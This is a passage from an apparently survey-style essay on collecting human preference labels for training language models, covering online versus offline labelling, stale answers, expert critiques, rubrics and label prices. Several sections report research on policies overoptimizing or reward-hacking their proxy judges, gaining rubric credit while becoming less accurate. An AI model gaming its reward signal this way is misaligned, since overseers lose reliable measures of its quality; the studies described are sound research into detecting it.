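However, labels collected before training can work better than labels collected during it. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, with DPO on its own answers. In the offline version, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt before training, a reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring answer was paired with a clearly worse one. In the online version, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them. On a set of Danish tests, the offline version gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score.

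Zhang and colleagues blame overoptimization, with the policy exploiting the reward model's biases more at each step. Offline training uses the reward model to score answers only once, and those answers are ordinary ones. This explanation is plausible, but overoptimization usually begins with an improvement, and the online run never improved much. Having 16 answers to choose from instead of 64 might explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

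The experiment used no fresh labels, so it isn't evidence against them. Its reward model came from outside the project, was trained only on English preferences, and stayed fixed throughout. In Asghari and colleagues' online method, the reward model was updated after every 64 labels, so if the policy began to exploit a mistake in it, the next labels could correct that mistake.

This result is harder to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that online training did help with a fixed proxy. One difference is that their proxy was trained on the same datasets as the starting policy, so at first it was scoring familiar kinds of answers. Zhang and colleagues' reward model may have been extrapolating from the start. If so, fresh answers help only while the reward model can still score them accurately.

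The same paper has some evidence in favour of on-policy data. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from a different model with 3 billion parameters, the gains shrank and in several languages disappeared. They conclude that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. But the other model was also weaker, so this test can't separate the effect of source from the effect of quality.

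### How old an answer can be

Even in online training, answers usually come from a slightly outdated policy. Writing long answers takes up much of the computing time, and machines sit idle if every update has to wait for the slowest answer. Asynchronous training avoids this by having some machines write answers while others update the policy, so the policy has changed by the time an answer is ready for training. Lambert notes that keeping training exactly on-policy slows it down substantially, and that perfect synchronization is technically impossible.

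The usual measure of staleness is policy lag, the number of updates between the model version that wrote an answer and the version now learning from it. Several versions can each write part of a long answer, so *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) defines the lag separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). In its experiments, allowing a larger lag slowed early training.

A moderate lag between generating answers and training on them seems to do little harm to performance. In *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 chatbot with 8 billion parameters in half the time of a synchronous run and matched its final performance. Of the methods they tried, online DPO lost the least performance when trained on old answers, and larger policies lost less than smaller ones. Further savings in computation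 did reduce performance. Tang and colleagues' result with light shuffling, which made some pairs slightly too old and others slightly too new, is also consistent with a moderate lag doing little harm.

Training on each fresh answer several times can also reduce how many are needed. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much old samples can influence an update, eight passes over each batch worked about as well as one. Training on answers that were already stale made PPO worse. Reuse can also reduce accuracy in longer runs. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that after 1,600 updates, accuracy was lower with 16 updates per batch of answers than with 4 for every algorithm tested.

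*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examined what goes wrong at high staleness in a popular algorithm that normally ignores an answer once its probability has changed too much. When the researchers relaxed that rule, the policy learned well from very old answers at first, then collapsed partway through training. They traced the collapse to updates that push down the probability of answers the current policy would now rarely write. Asghari and colleagues' nudge also weakens downward pushes, which may be part of why it prevents collapse.

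To correct for staleness, algorithms give more weight to old answers that have since become more probable. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the lag grows, a handful of answers can dominate an update. Its method makes smaller updates when this happens and adds a second correction to reduce noise, which kept training stable with answers up to 128 steps old. Developers also filter out stale data. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records which version of the policy wrote each token, drops answers with too few recent tokens, and ignores the old tokens in the rest.

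Most of these experiments used automatic scores, often on mathematics problems, where a correct solution stays correct. Human feedback adds a second delay, because the reward model is only as current as its latest labels. Reweighting or discarding old answers does not correct a reward model that misjudges new ones. A lag of 128 steps that is harmless for the answers could therefore be too long for the labels.

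KL divergence is a better basis for a limit than the number of steps, since one update can move the policy much further than another. A developer who has to wait a day for each batch of labels can keep training in the meantime, as long as the policy doesn't move far enough that day for the reward model to start failing.

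## Written feedback and the labels spent on checking

An expert who has spent half an hour reading two answers could explain their choice in a few more minutes, and the explanation may be more useful than the choice. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), GPT-3 revised its summaries to follow people's written comments. After training on the revisions, it summarized roughly as well as people do, using only 100 samples of feedback. But the method improves particular answers and doesn't produce a reward model that can score the many new answers a long optimization run generates.

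### An expert who explains each score

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written feedback to keep a reward model up to date on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. A stronger model served as the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was another copy of the model being trained, given grading instructions.

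For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's score for every answer. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They report their other results as a share of that gain.

They also measured how much a policy could improve with a weak judge alone. This proxy followed the expert's grading instructions but did not learn from the expert's judgements, which were used only to decide when to stop. The method recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for research plans, so Qwen was a poor judge of fiction, while Haiku was already a fairly useful judge of plans.

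The full procedure is iterated collection with critiques instead of preference labels. Each round continues until the expert's scores start to fall. The expert's critiques of the policy's current answers are then used to update the proxy.

### Updating the proxy by prompt or by fine-tuning

Updating the proxy takes the fewest expert judgements when it is done by rewriting the grading instructions. The expert model read ten answers, along with its own critiques and the proxy's attempts at grading, and wrote a scoring guide for the proxy to follow. With four rounds, Qwen recovered up to 35% of the gain. That took about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than grading every story. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Haiku also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer judgements, but the weak judge alone had done as well.

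Adding complete examples of the expert's grading to the prompt mostly worked less well. The exception was giving the proxy two examples for each story topic, which also recovered about 35% but required about 5,000 judgements.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and added a new batch at fixed intervals.

| Run | First batch | Each later batch | Training steps between batches | Share of gain recovered |
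|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The heavy story run needed a third as many judgements as grading everything, and the ultra-light run needed about a twentieth. For plans, a tenth as many judgements were enough to recover the whole gain. Qwen wrote 64 stories per training step, or 32,000 between two ultra-light batches, and the expert read the equivalent of one in 21.

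The first batch of critiques has to be large. Fine-tuning Qwen on only a few lowered its agreement with the expert, and agreement rose above its starting level only with more data.

These savings don't measure the value of written reasons, because plain labels save work too. Ziegler and his co-authors trained their summarizers on at least 33 scored answers for every human label.

There is some evidence that the later batches helped because they were fresh. Ye and Benton trained a new Qwen policy from scratch against the proxy from each successive round. Training against the second- and third-round proxies produced the full gain, but training against the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. The later proxies had also been trained on more critiques in total, but if that were the main reason, they should have been better from the start. Instead,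 all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original policy's, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps.

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact multiples. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, and runs differing only in random seed could begin to overoptimize at quite different points. Their expert was a model following a fixed prompt, and its repeated scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points. A group of human editors would probably disagree more.

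### Why bare scores were not enough

To test whether the written feedback mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as many judgements as in the heavy run. The policy overoptimized against this proxy within 200 steps after every update, whereas the heavy run had gone 800 steps between updates. Each new batch of scores restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement collapsed again as the policy changed.

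A likely reason is that many different rules can produce the same scores. A score out of 100 carries less than seven bits of information, and noise reduces that further. If the best stories in a batch are both coherent and rich in description, scores alone don't show which quality the expert valued, and the policy may learn to add too much description. A critique that names a gap in the plot shows that the expert valued coherence, and it gives the proxy a criterion that also applies to stories unlike any in the batch.

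However, the proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately, as an ordinary reward model does. Some of the extra robustness may come from the proxy's own reasoning rather than the expert's.

Ye and Benton also tried using expert critiques without scores. They showed the proxy the expert's critique as a hint and had it write its own grading. They discarded any grading that mentioned the hint, then trained the proxy to produce the remaining gradings without seeing the critique. With the ultra-light batch sizes, this again recovered about 80% of the gain. Experts may therefore not need to give scores, which would help because people often find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently.

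A fairer test of reasons compares two judges that both write critiques, only one of which has learned from human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using judge models that compare two answers. Rewarding such a judge only for the right choice gives a weak training signal, since a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model, chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The team therefore added a reward for making the same main points as a human critique of the same pair.

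This raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports an average of 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The difference was larger after optimization. When Wang and colleagues trained one policy against each judge, the policy whose judge had learned from human critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, according to four other AI models. So a small gain in accuracy on fixed tests can understate how much written reasons help. This is consistent with the quick collapse of the score-only proxy.

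Developers may not need a written reason for every label. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 60,000 preference pairs and varied how many came with a human critique, testing none, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Performance rose at each step, and the gain was already visible with few critiques. The method turns critiques into checklists of points that a good judgement should cover, and trains a helper model to write similar checklists for the other pairs. With 12,000 critiques, a judge with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.2% on seven tests, against 65.9% when trained on labels alone. The critiques don't account for all of that gain, because the method also gives the judge a second attempt at pairs it keeps getting wrong.

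*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a much larger effect on an unfamiliar task. Adding reasons to a quarter of the pairs raised a reward model's accuracy from 54.0% to 78.3%. The labels compared trajectories (recorded sequences of actions) rather than text, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models.

Human critiques can also stay useful while the judge changes. Wang and colleagues trained a scorer to estimate the quality of the judge's critiques on pairs that had no human critique. The scorer became less accurate as the judge's writing changed if they left it fixed, but stayed accurate if they kept retraining it. The retraining needed no new human writing, because they could compare the same human critiques with whatever the judge now wrote. This works only while the answers under review stay the same, because someone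 has to read any new answers a policy writes.

### What it costs to know whether training is working

Developers also need expert judgements to find out when to stop. In the prompt-based runs, the expert graded 100 new answers after every 50 training steps, and Ye and Benton updated the proxy once the average grade had clearly fallen. They checked so often because they found overoptimization hard to reverse. At that rate, checking a 700-step run uses 1,400 judgements.

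Choosing between proxies took even more labels. Among scoring guides written in the same way, the correlation between a guide's grades and the expert's varied by around 0.1. Ye and Benton therefore generated 20 guides for the story task in each round, compared them on 800 stories that the expert had graded, and combined the best three. Each guide took ten critiques to write, far fewer than the 800 judgements used to choose among them. Four rounds would take 3,200 judgements, about the whole budget of the run, although some judgements served more than one purpose.

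Comparing proxies takes more judgements than detecting a drop in quality. If story scores typically differ by 10 points (an invented figure), the average of 100 scores is accurate to about 1 point, which is enough to detect serious damage. The error in a weak correlation is roughly 1/√n, so 100 judgements give an error of about 0.1, which is as large as the differences between proxies. With 1,000 judgements, the error falls to about 0.03. Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement of agreement takes on the order of 1,000 samples.

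Their measure of agreement comes from a simple approximation. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of answers to the same prompt. If each training step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, then

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (proxy advantage × expert advantage)

where η is the size of the step. Training should therefore help as long as the two advantages are positively correlated. In practice this was too optimistic, and often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long answers, may explain the difference. Measuring agreement before training therefore can't replace checks during it.

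Fine-tuning a proxy makes better use of human judgements than adding critiques to its prompt. A prompted proxy can use only five or ten full critiques, so those runs used the other judgements for measurement. A fine-tuned proxy can learn from thousands, and the average score in each new batch also shows whether the policy is still improving. The ultra-light run used roughly 7,500 judgements, about two and a half times as many as were used with the scoring guides, and recovered more than twice as much of the gain.

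Ye and Benton also tested whether the expert's critiques were more useful when the answers were chosen for being informative. They tried the answers that the proxy graded least consistently and those on which proxy and expert disagreed most, but neither method beat random selection. Two guides written from the same answers differed more than guides based on different selection methods. Asghari and colleagues did benefit from choosing disputed pairs, but their reward model learned from thousands of labels, while Ye and Benton put only a handful of critiques into each prompt. Ye and Benton did not test selection for a fine-tuned proxy, so their result is little evidence about whether it would help there.

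### Rubrics that experts write in advance

An expert can also write a rubric for a prompt before the policy has produced any answers. The rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge checks every answer against them. The judge can use the same rubric to grade thousands of answers, so the expert's work no longer grows with the length of training.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, collected human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday training prompts and 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The everyday rubrics had about 10 criteria each, and the expert rubrics had 18. On new everyday prompts, a policy trained with the human rubrics won 62% of comparisons, while one trained with model-written rubrics won 53%.

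A model can still overoptimize a fixed rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade its answers to a separate medical test. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

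Better judging removes only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked the criteria for which a policy newly earned credit from its training judge, and used three stronger models to check them. With a weak judge on medical prompts, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

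Yet even the policy trained with the strong judge got worse in ways its rubrics didn't cover. When the three models were given the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might go wrong.

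### Updating rubrics during training

The obvious remedy is to add criteria as new faults appear. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a model compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and writes about eight extra criteria per prompt. In their example, a question about testing for carbon dioxide, the original rubric gives a full score to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even if the answer adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. A new criterion could penalize that addition.

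With these updates, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. When corrected for answer length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) found in *DR Tulu* that updating rubrics while training a model to write research reports scored up to 2 points higher than using fixed rubrics, and the gap widened as training went on. Their system adds criteria against bad habits it detects, such as copying sources word for word, and drops criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad. The widening gap is consistent with fixed rubrics becoming outdated as the model changes.

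Researchers disagree about when to change the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates rubrics at every training step. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, wait until the answers to many prompts get high, nearly identical scores, from which the policy can learn little. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates cheating before training to find gaps in the rubric, on the grounds that updates during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

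Models write the new criteria in all of these methods, so the results show that revising rubrics helps, but not how much of the revision experts need to do. Some updates add no information about what people want. Chen and colleagues train their rubric writer to widen the gap between a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer while keeping them in the same order. If the old rubric gave the wrong answer a higher score, the new one will be trained to favor that answer by a wider margin.

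Instead of rewriting the criteria, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any particular one. In science this reduced the fall after the peak from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. It had little effect on the height of the peak, so it mainly helps a developer who can't check often enough to stop training at the peak.

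Frequent checks are expensive with rubrics too. Yang and colleagues checked every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Over 600 steps, that makes 30 checks, or 30,000 graded answers if each check covers all 1,000 prompts in the medical test. Few developers could afford to have doctors grade that many answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With a weak training judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the three stronger models' score peaked.

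This could save many expert judgements on when to stop, but only for one kind of failure. The stronger models' score was based on the same rubrics, so the check can't be expected to reveal faults that the rubrics leave out. To find those, a developer still needs people to compare some of the current answers without a rubric.

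## What a human label costs

Most of the price of a preference label is the time someone spends reading, so comparing a policy's current answers gets more expensive as they become longer and more specialized. A person can choose between two short chat answers in about a minute, while an expert comparing two pieces of professional work may need more than an hour. Published costs for a single judgement range from 7 cents to $86.

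### Crowd prices from 2017 to 2026

In early experiments, researchers reported the time spent on labeling instead of the money. Contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment, so the labels for one experiment cost at most a day's wages.

Prices for comparing text are easier to find from 2023 onwards. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, $18 an hour. It spent $1,000 on 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings, or about 17 cents a judgement. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price of 6.3 yuan (about 90 cents) for a pair judged by three people, or about 30 cents a judgement. In 2025, Liu and colleagues estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair, for judgements that took their annotators between ten seconds and five minutes.

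The lowest price, 7 cents per label, is also one of the most recent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid survey workers $1.45 for 20 simple choices. The researchers expected the survey to take 10 minutes, but it took 26 on average, so workers earned $3.33 an hour instead of the intended $8.70. At the intended wage, each choice would have cost 19 cents. The researchers also discarded all responses from workers who failed more than three of ten attention checks, which raised the price of each usable label.

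Higher figures tend to be estimates. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human label costs 67 cents by applying Google Cloud's list price for classifying text, 11 cents per 50 words, to a 304-word task, though nobody paid that price for preference labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Those workers held whole conversations with a model to provoke harmful answers, so the figure covers much more work than choosing between two texts.

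The same problem affects the best-known estimate for a commercial model. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites a figure of about $8 million for Llama 2's preference data. That is $5.64 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta reported, but Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts, and the $8 million is an outsider's guess.

These prices show no clear trend over time. Much of the variation comes from differences in wages. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on the annotator's country and education. At those rates, a judgement that takes 57 seconds costs between 44 cents and $1.43.

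Even a cheap label costs far more than training on it once. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor rented for $1.75 an hour. That is about $0.0002 per example (the paper prints $0.00001, which doesn't match its other figures). A 50-cent label would cost nearly 3,000 times as much. Reinforcement learning reduces this difference, because the policy writes and learns from many answers for every label.

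Developers can also pay for several opinions on each pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on pairs that several people had judged. Taking the majority of three labels raised that to 77%. OpenAI still usually bought only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. It also found that removing low-confidence labels, or labels from people who agreed less with others, generally didn't improve the reward model. On this evidence, a developer with money for three labels should usually label three pairs once each rather than one pair three times.

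### How the price rises with the work

Several projects have timed their labellers. The table converts those times to costs using the wages advertised by Data Annotation, a subsidiary of the large data vendor Surge AI. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, in August 2026 the advertised wages were $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The last row uses the specialist wage.

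| What people compared | Time per comparison | Pay at 2026 wages |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1–2 seconds (2017) | 3–5 seconds | $0.02–0.07 |
| Short chat answers (2026) | 57 seconds | $0.40–0.79 |
| Summaries of book passages (2021) | 2.3 minutes | $0.96–1.92 |
| Long answers to hard questions (2025) | 7 minutes | $2.91–5.82 |
| Researched answers with sources (2021) | 10 minutes | $4.17–8.33 |
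| Professional work (2025) | 109 minutes | $136–273 |

The time for chat answers comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), in which 21 people each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. That time excludes idle pauses, so the paid time would be somewhat longer. The ten minutes for researched answers comes from *WebGPT*.

The figure for professional work comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation compared work by models and people, such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents, without being told which was which. They also had to read the request and any reference files, and write a detailed justification. The 109 minutes is the average for an expert's first comparison on a given task. Later comparisons on the same task were presumably quicker, but the average across all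 comparisons was still over an hour.

Patwardhan and colleagues valued those 109 minutes at $86, using the median wage for each occupation. They note that this probably understates the cost, because their experts averaged 14 years of experience. Doing one of the tasks took 404 minutes, worth $361, so judging the work cost about a quarter as much as doing it.

Professional work takes about 115 times as long to judge as a short chat answer, and the specialist's hourly wage is three times as high, so each label costs hundreds of times more. There is no sign that these labels are less noisy. The GDPval experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with 72% for OpenAI's summary labellers and 73% for WebGPT's, although the three projects measured agreement somewhat differently. Each label also still carries at most one bit of information.

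Labelling costs less when people judge several answers after reading the source material once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They typically compared three summaries in every combination, which cut the average time per comparison from 4 minutes to 2.3. The three comparisons overlap, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C, so ranking three summaries gives log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of information instead of the 3 bits that three independent comparisons would give. Each comparison took 42% less time but carried 14% less information.

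The saving should be larger where reading takes most of the time, as it probably does with professional work. But the saving requires collecting more labels on fewer prompts, and Hou and colleagues found that reward models learned more from a wider range of prompts.

Explanations also add relatively little time when the answers take long to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, if they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. The marked passages provided material for about nine further training pairs. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, explaining a choice aloud added about five minutes to a judgement that had taken less than a minute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because marking passages is quicker than giving a full spoken account.

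### How developers buy labels

Most large buyers go through a vendor that recruits, screens and manages the labellers. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and awkward cases. Labels then arrive weekly, typically for six weeks. The first deliveries are mainly for calibration, and buyers expect to throw away a larger share of them for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A small contract costs about $500,000.

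Discarding labels that have been paid for raises the effective price of the rest. If labels arrive in six equal deliveries and the buyer rejects half the labels in the first two, a sixth of all the labels are lost and each remaining one costs 20% more.

Poor preparation can waste much more than that. A buyer whose training pipeline isn't ready can't tell the vendor what to change while there is still time, and the data becomes outdated before anyone uses it. Lambert describes first-time buyers who spend the last weeks of a contract collecting labels on answers from models they have little confidence in, because the contract requires it. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a finished model.

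Buying labels this way suits collection in rounds. Six weekly deliveries allow at most six updates based on new labels, and fewer if the first deliveries are only useful for calibration. The online method that Asghari and colleagues tested would need more than 300 updates to use 20,000 labels, and a vendor can't easily keep people waiting for each new batch of 64 questions.

Another reason to buy labels in bulk is that the cost of training and checking labellers is easier to justify for thousands of labels than for a few hundred. Everyone who compared answers for WebGPT first did a paid trial lasting a few hours. They also judged about 100 pairs that the researchers had judged, which at ten minutes a pair takes about 17 hours. OpenAI's summary labellers had paid training too, and afterwards 10% to 20% of their questions came from a shared pool that the researchers used to check agreement.

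Continuous collection is more realistic for a developer with its own annotators and short answers to judge. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That rate would supply about 40 batches of 64 labels a week and reach 20,000 labels in seven to ten weeks. For expert work, grading a batch of 64 would take 116 hours at the GDPval pace. Sixty-four experts could finish it in an afternoon, but all of them would have to be paid to be on call whenever the policy had new answers.

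### What the industry's totals include

Vendors' revenue is sometimes used as evidence of what human feedback costs. The best-known example is Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They then added up the reported computing costs of the final training runs for six models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenue total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

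The two totals don't cover the same activity. The first includes everything the vendors sold, to every customer and for every model, whether or not the data was used. It omits data that laboratories collected with their own staff, which makes it too low. The second covers only six successful runs, and leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and the cost of building data centres. The proportion looks very different when the comparison is with all computing. Contrary Research cites an estimate by the chief executive of Turing, a company that sells data, that AI companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing.

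Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that Mercor, then a very young company, accounts for most of the increase. The 88-fold figure can't be the growth in the group's combined revenue. Scale AI alone took in $870 million in 2024, and even if the group's total was $2 billion, an 88-fold rise would mean the group had earned only $23 million in 2023.

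Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing at a tenth of that price. But these samples were problems with answers that a program can check, and MiniMax did not disclose what it paid for them. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues use for a preference label, 140,000 samples would cost $182,000, well below the computing cost. The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that expert-written training problems can cost more than a final training run, but we can learn very little from it about the cost of preference labels.

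Spending has grown a great deal since 2024. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that by the end of October Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year. That estimate scales a recent rate up to twelve months, so it can't be compared directly with the half-year total. Surge discloses little about its finances, and the latest revenue figure in Contrary Research's profile of the company is $1.2 billion for 2024.

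Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. At that rate, a buyer would pay about $1.50 for every dollar an expert earns.

Neither company publishes how much of its revenue comes from preference labels, and both now sell many other products and services. In November 2026, when announcing $750 million of new investment, Mercor's chief executive described its business as evaluating and training models for laboratories and other companies (Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor had bought Deeptune in July (Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Deeptune designs training environments, which are simulated software in which a model practises tasks and receives automatic scores. Surge sells environments too, and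 markets them as its biggest product. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year.

Rubrics account for some of the rest. *Feeding the machine*, a late 2025 feature on the data industry, reports that experts often spend ten hours or more on one rubric, and that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. At the specialist wages above, ten hours costs $750 to $1,500. Ten thousand rubrics would cost about $7.5 million to $15 million, at least roughly as much as the estimate for all of Llama 2's preference data.

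The same feature puts the laboratories' total spending on training data at more than $10 billion in 2025, based on rough estimates from investors and people in the industry. Surge's chief executive said that laboratories were still buying the older kinds of data. At $1.30 each, one percent of $10 billion would buy 77 million labels, more than 50 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. Because even that many labels would be such a small share of total spending, it's impossible to tell from the total whether developers are buying more or fewer preference labels than before.

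### A budget for four rounds

The cost of iterated collection is the number of labels per round, times the number of rounds, times the price of a label. The table uses four rounds of 5,000 labels, as in the earlier example of proportional growth. For chat answers, labellers are paid $1.30 per label, which is generous for a minute's work and can also cover time spent writing prompts. For professional work, they are paid $86 per label, the figure from GDPval. In both cases, the vendor keeps a third of the price.

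| | Short chat answers | Professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in total | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pay per label | $1.30 | $86 |
| Total pay | $26,000 | $1.7 million |
| Price including the vendor's share | $39,000 | $2.6 million |
| Time spent judging | 320 hours | 36,000 hours |

At the wages Surge advertises for specialists, the cost of the professional labels would rise to between $4.1 million and $8.2 million. Recruiting the experts may be harder than paying them, because a vendor would need about 114 people in the right occupations working full time to complete each round in two weeks. At the $86 rate, a $500,000 contract would pay for about 3,900 of these labels, which isn't enough for one round.

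Smaller rounds would be cheaper, but training on too few labels can make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on human preferences between summaries. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 labels. It took about 6,000 labels, or $7,800 at their price, to get back to the starting level, and 12,000 to reach 53%. The other two models they tested could hardly summarize before training, so they had little skill to lose. If a task with expert judges also needed 6,000 labels, at $86 each, the judges' pay would exceed $500,000 before the model improved on its starting point, though the number needed will differ between tasks.

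The price of a label also determines how much money a developer saves by using labels more efficiently. For chat answers, the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues found in simulation would cut the cost from $390,000 to $39,000. A developer might reasonably pay the difference to avoid building a system for continuous collection. For professional work, the same saving would cut the cost from $26 million to $2.6 million, and the difference would pay for a lot of engineering. But continuous collection is also much harder if each label takes two hours and comes from an expert the vendor must book weeks ahead. Collecting labels in large rounds, with carefully chosen pairs, is a more practical way to get part of the saving.

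## Feedback from users of deployed products

Users of an AI product judge its answers when they accept or delete suggested code, press a thumbs-up button, or complain in their next message. These reactions nearly always concern something the current model has just written, so they are on-policy, and they are the most plentiful source of such labels. They also cost far less than paid labels and don't depend on a vendor's schedule. But users react while trying to get something done, and the answer that pleases them at that moment may not be the better one.

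### Accepted and rejected code

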